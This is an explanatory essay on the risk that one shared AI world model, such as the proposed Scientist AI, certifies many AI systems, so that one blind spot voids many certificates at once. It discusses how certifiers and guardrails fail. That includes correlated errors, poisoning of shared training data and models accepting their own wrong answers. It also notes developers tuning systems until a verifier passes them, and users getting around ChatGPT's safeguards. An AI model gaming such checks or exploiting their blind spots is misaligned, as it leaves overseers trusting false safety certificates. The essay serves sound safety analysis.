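# Monoculture risk when one AI world model is used to certify many AI systems

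## How one AI world model could come to certify many systems

Some AI safety researchers want developers to prove that an AI system is safe before anyone deploys it. Such a proof needs a world model: a mathematical or learned description of how the world responds to what the system does. The monoculture risk is that if many developers take their world model from the same source, one mistake in it can make many proofs worthless at once. This kind of certification is still a proposal, and nobody uses it yet.

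Suppose a regulator one day has to approve three systems. A utility wants an AI controller to balance supply and demand on its power grid, a courier company wants robots that carry parcels along city pavements, and an investment firm wants an agent that trades electricity contracts without a human approving each order. The regulator asks each company to show that its system has less than a one in ten thousand chance of causing serious harm in a year of operation. None of the companies can model weather, crowds, markets and machinery on its own, so all three go to the same provider, an organisation that builds and maintains a world model for certification, and all three systems pass.

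Suppose the provider's model treats heatwaves as regional events, because its data contain no heatwave that covered a whole continent. When one comes, the grid controller counts on imports that neighbouring countries can't spare. Blackouts shut the robots' charging depots, and the robots stall on crowded pavements. The trading agent holds contracts that pay out only if prices in different countries diverge, but the prices rise together. All three certificates were wrong for the same reason, even though the companies have no hardware, code or staff in common.

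### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this style of certification and gave it a general definition. The paper criticizes the current reliance on testing, which can find failures but can't reliably estimate how many it missed. It notes that ChatGPT was evaluated for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. It cites civil engineering as a precedent for a better approach. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

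A "guaranteed safe" system comes with three things besides the AI itself:

- A world model, which answers questions about what would happen after a given action. For the delivery robot it would have to cover kerbs, wet surfaces, sensor faults and the way pedestrians move.
- A safety specification, which is a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The robot's might be that it injures someone with a probability below one in ten thousand per year. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society settle the tolerable level of risk through collective deliberation.
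- A verifier, the procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification, given the world model. It may produce a formal proof, or an upper limit on the probability of harm (a harm bound), or an estimate that converges on such a limit as computing time grows.

The certificate is a guarantee that holds only relative to the world model used to produce it. The method does not depend on how developers built the AI, so the AI can remain a black box. This is partly why a shared service is conceivable, since the same apparatus could in principle check a grid controller and a trading agent whose internals have nothing in common.

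### Why a correct proof can miss a hazard

In the formal definition, a policy π is the system's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed so far. A world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification assigns each pair of policy and model a value between 0 and 1. The verifier V computes or estimates that value, and the system qualifies if V(π, *m*) falls in a permitted range, so the result depends on the world model as well as the policy.

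V depends only on the policy and the model, not on the actual world. If two worlds differ only in whether continent-wide heatwaves happen, and the model leaves such heatwaves out, V(π, *m*) is the same in both. The controller is therefore certified in both worlds, though it is safe in one and dangerous in the other. A stronger proof technique wouldn't help, because the proof contained no error. A blind spot is a hazard that the world model omits or rates as far too unlikely. A false certificate is a certificate for a system that is not in fact safe enough.

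Dalrymple and colleagues' definition says the world model should cover every potential future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, should err on the side of allowing too much. They suggest, for example, that a model can list a range of things a person might do instead of predicting what the person will do. The verifier then checks the system against everything in that range. If the model lets pedestrians move in any direction at up to running speed, a robot's certificate holds for all of them, but not for a child on a faster electric scooter. The verifier cannot detect that the scooter is missing, so somebody has to judge from outside whether the range is wide enough.

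If modellers can say how often their model errs, they can include that uncertainty in the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model errs with probability at most ε at each step, so a property proved over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability falls to about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. The calculation also needs a trustworthy ε, and where the model has a blind spot, the modellers' ε is too low.

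Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every method of making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is their reply to the possible objection that the world is too complex for this approach. The reply seems right, but it also means that many certificates can depend on the same explicit assumption.

### How good the world model is

World models differ enormously in strength. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would give if it worked:

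- Level 0: there is no world model, and the assumptions stay implicit in the training data.
- Level 1: the world model is a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models. Testers can check whether it gives enough credence to models that human scientists have written.
- Level 3: human experts fully audit the causal models, which may still come from a machine.
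- Level 4: the models carry a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics.
- Level 5: there is again no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

A single system can mix levels, with a strong model of its own sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. Engineers have written adequate models by hand for some aircraft controllers, and a company that can do that has little need for an outside supplier. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that hand-writing will work for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. Models for those systems have to come from machine learning or some other automatic process. The trading agent clearly belongs in this group, and the robot does to some extent. Demand for a shared supplier should therefore be strongest around Levels 1 and 2, where human experts have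 checked the least. The Level 2 test is useful but partial, because it can reveal that a model neglects an existing scientific theory but not a hazard that no scientist has modelled.

The definition also leaves open how many world models a guarantee uses. It allows a "single, set of, or distribution of" world models, so a regulator could require a system to pass against several and stay within the framework. But the regulator doesn't have to, and one provider can build a whole set of models from one body of data. The framework doesn't assume that systems share a world model, either. In the worked examples of Dalrymple and colleagues, each application has its own: a model of the human body for a diagnostic system, a range of home layouts for a household robot, and the link between molecular structure and disease for a system that screens DNA orders.

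### Scientist AI as a possible supplier

One candidate for a general-purpose learned model is Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's proposed AI that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio co-authored the guaranteed-safe framework, which places his approach at Level 2 (or Level 4, if the model passes additional checks). *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents the design as a safer path than building more capable AI agents.

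It has two components. The first, which they too call a world model, generates causal theories that might explain the data and gives each a weight. The weights form the posterior: the probabilities of the competing theories after taking the data into account. A theory gains weight by predicting the data well and loses it by being long. Ten extra bits of description cut its starting weight by a factor of 1,024. The second component, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the theories. In symbols, for a question X, an answer Y, data D and theories T:

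P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T), summing over T

Nobody can compute this sum exactly for a realistic range of theories, so a neural network approximates it. Bengio and colleagues design the training objective to have a single best solution, and they expect more computing power to bring the network closer to it.

LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, describes the system's training in *The Case for Scientist AI*. The central component is a "Predictor" that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true, such as 0.05 for rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. The training data separate facts from claims. A measurement is entered as a fact, while a contested opinion is entered only as the fact that a certain person expressed it, and the Predictor has to work out how likely the opinion is to be true. The training signal depends on how well the probabilities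 fit a fixed dataset, not on what happens after someone reads them, so the Predictor should have no incentive to slant its answers. That is an attractive property in a model used to certify other systems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio's team, gives the formal argument, though LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes.

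To turn predictions into decisions, Bengio and colleagues use Scientist AI as a guardrail for another AI. When the other AI proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action breaks the safety rule under at least one plausible reading of it. If the estimate is above a threshold, the guardrail rejects the action. People choose the threshold according to how much risk they will tolerate.

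LawZero's version adds a comparison with doing nothing. In its example, a user asks whether a particular procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would. The system then estimates the probability of harm if it releases that figure and the probability of the same harm if it withholds it. The estimated chance of harm from release is 30%, far too high for a toxin, so the user gets no prediction.

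Both describe a guardrail, which judges one action or answer at a time, whereas a certificate covers a system's behaviour over a period. The difference is small, because Bengio and colleagues also want Scientist AI to evaluate an agent's policy during training and generate stress tests before deployment, and Dalrymple and colleagues count both advance checks and run-time checks as guaranteed safe AI. Still, using one Scientist AI to certify many companies' products would go further than the guardrail Bengio and colleagues describe.

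A small calculation with invented numbers shows what a blind spot looks like in such a system. Say the model holds three theories about the power grid:

| Theory | Weight | Chance of serious harm if true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demand patterns | 0.70 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| More frequent regional heatwaves | 0.25 | 1% | 0.25% |
| Continent-wide heatwaves | 0.05 | 40% | 2.00% |

The total is 2.32%, which is above the 1% threshold, so the grid controller fails. If training never produced the third theory, the other two share all the weight, the total drops to about 0.34%, and the controller passes. Averaging over theories protects against overconfidence in any one of them, but not against missing a theory that training never produced.

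### Why developers would end up sharing

The simplest reason one world model could come to certify many systems is cost. If a world model costs F to build and each certification costs *c* to run, then N certifications cost F/N + *c* each. With hypothetical costs of $500 million to build the model and $1 million to run each certification, ten certifications would cost $51 million each, and five hundred would cost $2 million each. Dalrymple and colleagues count this as an advantage of their approach over testing, since developers must pay for a thorough set of tests again with every new system. They are discussing specifications and verification methods, but the same reasoning applies to the world model. With Scientist AI, accuracy should also rise with computing power, so the provider with the largest budget could fairly claim to have the best model, which would give new customers a reason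 to choose it.

Expertise is scarce too. Dalrymple and colleagues note that strong guarantees take highly specialised labour even for simple properties of software, and they hope AI will do most of that work. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is funding tools for this. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of ARIA's programme of the same name, programme director Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which humans will have to audit with care. Automating proofs would therefore shift the shortage to people who can tell whether a world model has left something out, and a regulator with few such people would rather have them study one model than twelve.

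Regulators would also want results they can compare. Bounds of one in ten thousand from two different models don't mean the same thing, since each holds only relative to its own model. Using a common model makes the bounds comparable. A common model also helps parties who don't trust each other. Dalrymple and colleagues compare certificates that everyone can audit to the inspections that made nuclear treaties possible, and such certificates are easier to accept when everyone has already accepted the underlying model.

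Several AI world models may be used instead of one, because specialised systems may do better with specialised models and governments may not want to depend on a foreign provider. *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (Government of Canada, 2026) lists reducing strategic technology dependencies among the alliance's purposes, which would favour separate national or regional models. But the declaration also identifies work with LawZero as a possible area of cooperation, so the two governments may end up backing the same model despite their concern for sovereignty.

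### Degrees of monoculture

Monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that share major components. Its opposite, polyculture, means that different decision-makers rely on different models. In certification the sharing can take three forms:

- Everyone uses the same model. The grid controller, the robot and the trading agent all pass against one version from one provider, and any blind spot in it applies to all three.
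- Everyone uses the same provider but different versions. The utility got its certificate from last year's release and the courier company from this year's. The provider will have corrected the errors it knows about. The ones it has not noticed probably carry over, because the new release draws on much the same data and the same staff's judgement about what matters.
- Developers use different providers whose models share data or methods. The certificates carry different names, and a regulator could easily take them for independent opinions.

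Sharing between separate providers is the hardest form to see from outside, and it can arise in several ways. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would make guardrails by fine-tuning existing large language models, so two providers could start from the same model. In the long term, they want a training objective with a single best solution. Two providers with the same data and the same preference for short theories would then approach the same posterior, including its gaps, as their computing power grew. Providers could also share tools. ARIA's programme aims to produce an open-source toolkit and a common mathematical foundation in which modellers from many fields can express and combine their models. That would make world models easier to build, which favours polyculture, but they would all rest on the same foundation.

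### Where things stand

LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, announced on 16 September 2026 that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reported that the money will pay for a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. In a July 2026 release, LawZero presents Scientist AI as a research tool and a way to monitor frontier AI systems and block their harmful actions.

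ARIA's programme has moved away from certification as a condition of deployment. Under its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeeper" frameworks, similar to those Dalrymple and colleagues describe. In the 2026 version, Ammann writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely". The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, with cybersecurity first. It has also moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to its mathematical tools, partly because AI has progressed faster than it expected. It is due to finish at the end of 2027.

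No shared certification regime is operating, and neither organisation has announced one. The decisions that would produce or prevent a monoculture are still open, including whose model a regulator accepts and whether one model is enough.

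## What happens to the certificates when the shared model is wrong

Suppose a regulator settles on one provider, and a hundred companies get their certificates from its world model. As in the earlier example, the model leaves out continent-wide heatwaves. The gap turns into false certificates as follows:

1. The provider trains the model on records in which some neighbouring country always had electricity to spare.
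2. Each company writes its own safety specification and runs the verifier. A rail operator asks about its signalling, and a hospital group asks about its drug-dispensing robots. The questions differ, but every run draws its possible futures from the same model, and none of those futures contains the heatwave.
3. Every run returns a valid proof, and outside experts who recheck the proofs with different software confirm them.
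4. The companies deploy their systems, and several ordinary summers pass without an accident.
5. The heatwave comes. Within the same week, every system that relied on imported electricity becomes dangerous.

The outside experts' agreement is no evidence against the gap, since they all start from the same premises. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian AI research organisation Gradient Institute, describes the same problem in groups of AI agents. A human overseer can't tell a shared error from real agreement, because in both cases the overseer sees several checkers reach the same answer.

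The accident-free summers are also weaker evidence than they look. A heatwave reaches either all hundred systems or none, so ten years of operation give the companies only ten summers of experience with this hazard. At 95% confidence, ten summers without a failure can't rule out a 25% yearly chance of failure. If each system faced separate dangers, the same record would count as a thousand independent system-years and would rule out a yearly failure rate above about 0.3%.

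Companies may also unintentionally make gaps in the shared model more dangerous. When a grid controller fails certification, its developer changes it until it passes, and those changes remove only the dangers that the model includes. The easiest way to pass may even be to cut a margin that looks unnecessary in the model, such as spare generating capacity needed only in a continent-wide heatwave. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) makes a similar conjecture about a language model that improves with a verifier's feedback. The language model can't learn from errors that the verifier misses, so those errors stay near their original rate while the detected errors fall.

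### One hundred systems with the same average risk

A hypothetical example shows how sharing a model affects the risk. Suppose 100 systems each have a 1% chance that their certificate is false, and assume for simplicity that every false certificate leads to a failure.

If the errors are independent, the expected number of failures is 1. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and the chance of ten or more is below one in ten million.

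If all 100 systems share one world model, and any error in it would make all of them fail, the expected number of failures is still 1. But there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all 100 do.

Each company faces the same 1% risk in both cases, and an insurer that looked only at the average would charge the same premium. But sharing a model makes failures much rarer and much bigger. On average, out of a hundred regulators in this position, ninety-nine would see no false certificates and one would see a hundred at once.

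### When clustered failures do more damage

Whether this matters depends on how damage grows with the number of failures. If each failure adds the same damage, the expected damage in both cases equals the damage from a single failure.

If damage grows with the square of the number of failures, two failures do 4 units of damage and a hundred do 10,000. The expected damage is then

N × p + N × (N − 1) × p₂

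where N is the number of systems, p is the chance that a given system fails, and p₂ is the chance that two given systems both fail. With independent errors p₂ is 0.01 × 0.01, and the formula gives 1 + 0.99, or about 2 units. With a shared model p₂ is 0.01, because whenever one system fails the other does too, and the formula gives 1 + 99 = 100 units. So the shared model is about fifty times worse, entirely because of p₂.

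Many harms are additive. A delivery robot knocking someone over in Lyon does not make a similar accident in Osaka any worse. The same is true when a diagnostic program misses a tumour or a tax assistant gives bad advice, as long as hospitals and courts have room for the victims.

Harms grow faster than the number of failures when the systems normally back each other up. Neighbouring grids can cover for one controller that runs short, but not for a hundred that run short together. If one hospital's equipment fails, ambulances can drive to the next hospital, unless its equipment has failed too. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) note in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* that economic disruption tends to grow disproportionately as more banks fail at the same time. Additive harms can also start to grow this way, as when road injuries fill the emergency rooms.

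It is only a convenient assumption that damage grows with the square of the number of failures. If it grows with the number of failures to the power 1.5, the gap is smaller, with expected damage of about 1.4 units for independent errors and 10 for a shared model. The gap is much larger if there is a threshold. If a country can cope with nine failures but not ten, a shared model makes disaster more than 100,000 times as likely as independent errors would.

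Sharing a model is better for some harms. Dalrymple and colleagues cite experts who fear that advanced AI could permanently disempower humanity. If one uncontrolled system is enough to do that, only the chance of at least one failure matters, and that chance is 63% with independent errors and 1% with a shared model. The argument against monoculture is therefore strongest for harms in which many moderate failures add up to something society can't absorb, but it is weak, and may even reverse, for harms that a single system can cause alone.

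Companies choosing for themselves have little reason to weigh the risk of many certificates failing together. Beale and colleagues studied a similar conflict in a simplified banking system. A bank that spreads its investments lowers its own chance of failure, but if many banks spread theirs in the same way, they become more likely to fail together. Certification could produce the same conflict. Suppose each of the hundred companies can either build its own world model, with an independent 2% chance of a false certificate, or use the shared one, with a 1% chance that all hundred certificates are false. Sharing halves each company's own risk. But if damage grows with the square of the number of false certificates, sharing raises expected damage from about 6 units to 100. Expected damage would be lower with separate models even if each had a 9% chance of a false certificate.

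That comparison makes separate models look better than they are, because it treats their errors as fully independent, and AI models from different companies share many errors. The comparison still shows why a regulator can't leave the choice to the companies. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which is about firms that build services on the same few AI models, adds that no single firm can see the shared dependency on its own or fix it with its own controls.

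### When only part of the risk is shared

Real certificates would probably fall between the two extremes. The hundred companies might share a world model but write their own specifications and sensor descriptions, and a mistake in one of those would affect only the company that wrote it.

Reliability engineers deal with this mixture often. They call it a common-cause failure when several components fail together for one shared reason, such as a flood that reaches both the main pump and its backup. Their standard tool is the beta-factor model. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits it to Fleming and describes it as still the default in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. The model splits each component's failure rate λ into an independent part and a part due to events that take out the whole group:

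λ = λ(independent) + λ(common cause)

The beta factor, β, is the common-cause failure rate divided by the total failure rate. A β of zero means all failures are independent, and a β of one means every failure affects the whole group.

Suppose β is one half. Each of the 100 systems still has a 1% chance of a false certificate, but half a percentage point of that now comes from the shared world model. There is a 0.5% chance that all 100 fail together, which contributes 0.005 × 10,000 = 50 units of expected damage. The independent failures add a little under 1 unit, so the total is about 51. Other values of β give the following:

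| Share of risk from the common cause (β) | Chance of at least one false certificate | Chance that all 100 are false | Expected damage, if it grows with the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | practically zero | 2 |
| 1% | 63% | 0.01% | 3 |
| 5% | 62% | 0.05% | 7 |
| 10% | 60% | 0.1% | 12 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.5% | 51 |
| 100% | 1% | 1% | 100 |

Even a small common cause, with a β of 5%, more than triples the expected damage compared with fully independent errors. The chance of seeing at least one false certificate stays almost the same, so a regulator who tracked the routine false certificates would notice nothing.

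Nobody has a figure for β, the share of failures that have a common cause, when certificates rest on a single world model. It would presumably be high, since most of the assumptions behind each certificate come from that model. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* gives 1% to 10% as typical of well-designed redundant equipment and uses 50% as a stress scenario. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) apply the beta-factor model to AI systems that audit other AI systems. They derive a β of about 46% from the overlapping errors of one panel of AI judges, but they call it only indicative for auditing because those judges were scoring generated text.

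Certifying more systems with the same world model doesn't reduce the risk from that model's errors. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a version of this for a large group of AI agents built on one foundation model. Independent failures average out as the group grows, but the average loss in the worst cases never drops below a floor that the shared model sets. Separating the agents slows the spread of failures but doesn't lower the floor. Nagaraj and Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve system, call the paper preliminary and its numbers illustrative, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

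The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause hits every system, which doesn't suit certification well because a real blind spot may affect only some of them. The heatwave threatens the grid controller and the trading agent but not a translation program, and a warehouse robot with its own generator might keep working. Suppose that every blind spot affects a quarter of the 100 systems and that each system still has a 1% risk. The shared model must then have a 4% chance of containing such a blind spot, since any given system is in the affected quarter only one time in four. Expected damage is 0.04 × 25² = 25 units, which is a quarter of the damage in the all-or-nothing case but still more than ten times the damage from independent errors.

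β also doesn't determine how big the clusters are. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compares several models of shared shocks in systems of 30 components, all with the same β of 50% between any two components. At the first breakdown, about 2 components fail on average in one model and 15 in another. So a provider that measured how often two certificates fail together would still not know whether to expect many small clusters or a few large ones.

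### Other single points of failure

A missing hazard is only one way for a shared model to fail. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, separates single points of failure from two other reasons why many losses arrive together. One is an outside event that hits separate deployments at once. The other is a chain of interactions among the AI systems themselves. A shared world model is a single point of failure in several respects:

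- The provider's service can go down. Certificates already issued would stay valid, but no company could certify a new version or an urgent repair. Systems that use the world model as a live guardrail would be worse off, since they would have to either stop or carry on unguarded, all at the same moment. A permanent withdrawal is possible too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that many businesses may see their risks shift at once when a company retires a widely used model.
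- An update can be faulty. Nagaraj and Lee treat a bad update as a shock that reaches every dependent system at the same time, so the arithmetic is the same as for a blind spot. A bad update could also err in the cautious direction and fail a hundred systems that are perfectly safe. If the regulator then ordered all of them to stop, much as aviation authorities ground every aircraft of one type, the shutdown might do more harm than the systems would have done.
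- Someone can tamper with the training data or the model. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes how a single act of data poisoning can corrupt every AI system trained on the same material. LawZero's design offers some protection because it distrusts opinions, but it enters measurements as facts. Forged temperature records or laboratory results would therefore be more useful to a saboteur than false arguments.
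- The model can grow stale. Dalrymple and colleagues write that developers should assume conditions will shift, partly because powerful AI itself creates new situations. Their example is human drivers who behave more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them. An assumption about cautious drivers would then expire for every car company on the same day. The certified systems can also cause the shift. A hundred trading agents that each passed as if trading alone may all sell at the same signal, and the resulting crash appears in none of their proofs.
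- The surrounding tools can be wrong. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked guarantee, still depends on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the code that starts the machine, as Ghanem notes. A certification regime would have a proof checker and probably a library of standard specifications as well. If everyone uses the same ones, a mistake there has the same reach as a mistake in the world model.

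When someone is attacking the certified systems, sharing a model can raise the average number of failures as well as cluster them. The 100-system example treats errors as accidents, so sharing leaves the average at 1. But an attacker needs to find only one gap in the shared model, and that gap then works against every system. Suppose finding it costs $5 million and each vulnerable system is worth $100,000 to the attacker. The attack loses $4 million with ten certified systems and makes $5 million with a hundred, so the danger grows as more companies join. Nagaraj and Lee likewise conclude that the minimum loss rises with the number of systems when the attacker's prize grows with that number and the cost does not.

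Nagaraj and Lee also argue that monitoring can't remove the floor and that only limiting shared dependence in advance can. Their argument covers irreversible harm and depends heavily on the assumption that no review can intercept the irreversible action. A blackout is at least partly reversible, and a regulator who noticed the heatwave problem in the first country could still warn the others.

### When the certifier and the certified system share an ancestor

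So far the systems have shared little besides a certifier, but they may also share a base model with it. A base model is a large general-purpose model that a company adapts to its own use, and many AI products start from one. The short-term guardrails of Bengio and colleagues would too, and the utility could easily have built its grid controller from the same base model.

A controller can be safe by luck even against dangers the world model omits, but this is less likely when both come from the same base model. For example, if the world model omits continent-wide heatwaves, a separately developed controller may still be safe because its designer worried about imports and kept a reserve. But if both come from a base model whose training text rarely mentions such heatwaves, the controller is likely to neglect them too, and the certificate won't cover a danger the controller is unprepared for.

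Ghanem gives a formula for this. Let b be the chance that the system has a flaw in a given situation and t the chance that the certifier misses it. The chance that a flaw escapes is

average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance measures how far the system's flaw rate and the certifier's miss rate rise and fall together. Suppose 90% of situations are familiar and 10% are unusual. The system has a flaw in 2% of the familiar situations and 32% of the unusual ones, which is 5% overall. The certifier misses 5% of flaws in familiar situations and 55% in unusual ones, which averages 10% across all situations. If the errors were independent, a flaw would escape in 5% × 10% = 0.5% of situations. The figure here is 1.85%, nearly four times as high, because the flaws are concentrated where the certifier is weakest. Even unrelated systems have some of this overlap, since some situations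 are hard for all of them. Ghanem argues that a common ancestor makes the overlap stronger, but says nobody has yet measured it across a whole chain of building, defending and testing.

Direct evidence exists for a narrower case, in which a model checks its own work. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six AI models answer questions about medical images, then judge their own and each other's wrong answers without knowing which model had produced them. After adjustment for some models being more lenient and some errors more convincing, each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. Hiding the original answer didn't help much. When a model solved a question again from scratch after getting it wrong, it repeated the same error or a compatible one 79% of the time.

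These models were fairly small, the task was specialised, and a model checking itself is the closest possible match between checker and system. Two models that companies have adapted differently from one base should overlap less. Scientist AI's long-term design, trained from scratch to weigh theories, might overlap less again, though much of its data would be the same. I expect some of the effect to remain in all these cases, but its size is unknown.

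Adding more checkers from the same family helps only up to a point, as Ghanem and Al-Bander show with the beta-factor model. If each checker misses 10% of hazards and half of those misses come from the shared ancestor, two checkers together miss 5.3%, three miss 5.01%, and a hundred still miss 5%. Two checkers with independent errors would miss only 1%. The 5% floor depends on the model's assumption that every checker in the family is certain to miss some hazards. Correlated errors alone don't prove that such hazards exist, so Ghanem and Al-Bander treat the floor they calculate from real data as an upper limit.

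The same reasoning applies to guardrails. If the world model that certified the grid controller later serves as its guardrail, it will approve the controller's reliance on imports again for the same reason. Dung and Mai (2026) calculate in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time fail together once in ten billion cases, while ten perfectly correlated ones fail together 10% of the time.

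To look for shared misses, a provider has to test its certifier on mistakes that systems built from the same base model really make, and someone has to find those mistakes without relying on the certifier. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a verifier may do very well on random errors and still accept most of the errors its own generator tends to make. Planting artificial flaws in a grid controller would therefore overstate how good the certifier is.

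Checks that use no learned model don't inherit the shared model's errors. For example, an engineer could require every grid controller to get through a week without electricity imports, and a simple program could test this. The test would catch a controller that fails in those conditions even if the world model is wrong about them, but only because the engineer thought to include them.

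## What research on shared algorithms in hiring and lending found

Most research on algorithmic monoculture is about hiring, because many employers buy their screening software from the same few vendors, though some covers lending. This research is the closest available evidence on what happens when many decision-makers share one imperfect model. But several of the findings depend on applicants competing for a limited number of jobs, and AI systems would not compete for a limited number of certificates.

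### How a more accurate ranking can lead to worse hires

Formal study of the subject began with Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), which proved that a group of firms can make worse hires overall because they all adopted the same algorithm, even when it is more accurate for each firm on its own. This can happen without a shock or other unusual event.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Neither knows how good the candidates are, so each relies on a ranking that contains errors. A firm can make its own ranking, with errors independent of the other firm's, or use a vendor's. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but both firms would get the same one. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

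Suppose Ana is worth 10 to either firm, Ben 5 and Carla 0. The rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard formula for noisy rankings. In this model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides the probability of a ranking by a fixed number. Let that number be 2 for a firm's own ranking and 2.2 for the vendor's. A firm's own ranking then puts Ana first 57% of the time, and the vendor's does so 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is:

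| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the vendor's |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the vendor's | 6.41 | 6.19 |

Each firm gets a better hire by using the vendor's ranking, whatever its rival does, so both use it and average 6.19. They would have averaged 6.21 if both had kept their own rankings.

The loss arises because the firm that hires second no longer judges the candidates independently. If the shared list ranks Carla first, Ben second and Ana third, the firms hire Carla and Ben, leaving Ana unhired. With separate lists, the second firm's list may rank her higher. Ana goes unhired 12.4% of the time when the firms share the vendor's list and 11.6% of the time when they don't, even though the vendor's list is the better one.

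Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem says that for any accuracy of the firms' own rankings, there is a more accurate shared ranking that both will adopt and that leaves them worse off. It requires two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on the same list.
- The firm that hires second does better if the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking, since a worse judge leaves better people behind.

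The proof starts with a shared ranking that is no more accurate than the firms' own. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the shared ranking prefers its own. The proof then raises the shared ranking's accuracy until that firm is indifferent between the two. By the second condition, the firm's own ranking is worth less to it when its rival uses the shared ranking than when its rival also uses its own. At the point of indifference, the firm is therefore worse off if both firms use the shared ranking than if neither does. If the shared ranking becomes slightly more accurate, both firms strictly prefer it, but they would still be better off if neither used it.

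The conditions always hold in the Mallows model. With three candidates, they also hold when the errors follow a normal distribution or a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme errors. They can fail with Laplace errors and 15 candidates. In Plackett–Luce, another standard ranking model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one case with normally distributed errors, the loss is about 4%, and in one with three firms, the average value is 0.551 instead of 0.552. In the example with Ana, the paradox appears only if the vendor's number is between about 2.14 and 2.22, and above that range sharing is better for both firms. So the theorem shows that an algorithm that is more accurate for one user doesn't guarantee better results for all of them, but it doesn't show that sharing is usually harmful.

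The gap can be much larger with many firms. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, model a market in which every firm makes an offer to each applicant whose estimated value exceeds its cutoff. If the firms evaluate independently, an applicant gets a job whenever the highest of their estimates clears the cutoff. With enough firms, almost only the best applicants get jobs, even if each firm's estimates are poor. This doesn't hold if the errors include too many extreme values (very heavy tails), because the highest estimate then mostly reflects luck.

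Applicants may still prefer the shared algorithm. In Peng and Garg's model, the same number of people are hired with or without monoculture, but under monoculture everyone who is hired gets their first choice, because all firms rate an applicant the same way.

### Measuring shared failure

Firms suffer in these models because they miss good candidates. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) is about the people being judged, and in particular about outcome homogenization, in which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. It proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which predicts that if deployed systems share components such as training data or a base model, more people will get bad results from all of them.

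To test it they needed a measure that doesn't simply rise whenever the systems are inaccurate. They divide the observed rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent:

H = (observed rate at which all fail) / (product of the separate failure rates)

A value of 1 means the systems fail together only as often as chance predicts.

The measure carries over to certificates if a "failure" is a false certificate. Take two of the earlier hundred systems, each with a 1% chance of a false certificate. If they share a world model, both certificates are false 1% of the time, against 0.01% for independent errors:

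H = 0.01 / (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.01 / 0.0001 = 100

This number can be used in the earlier calculation for a hundred systems, where damage grows with the square of the number of failures. The chance that two given systems both fail is H × 0.0001, so expected damage is about 1 + 0.99 × H. As before, this gives 2 for independent errors (H = 1) and 100 for a shared model (H = 100). If H is 10, it gives 11.

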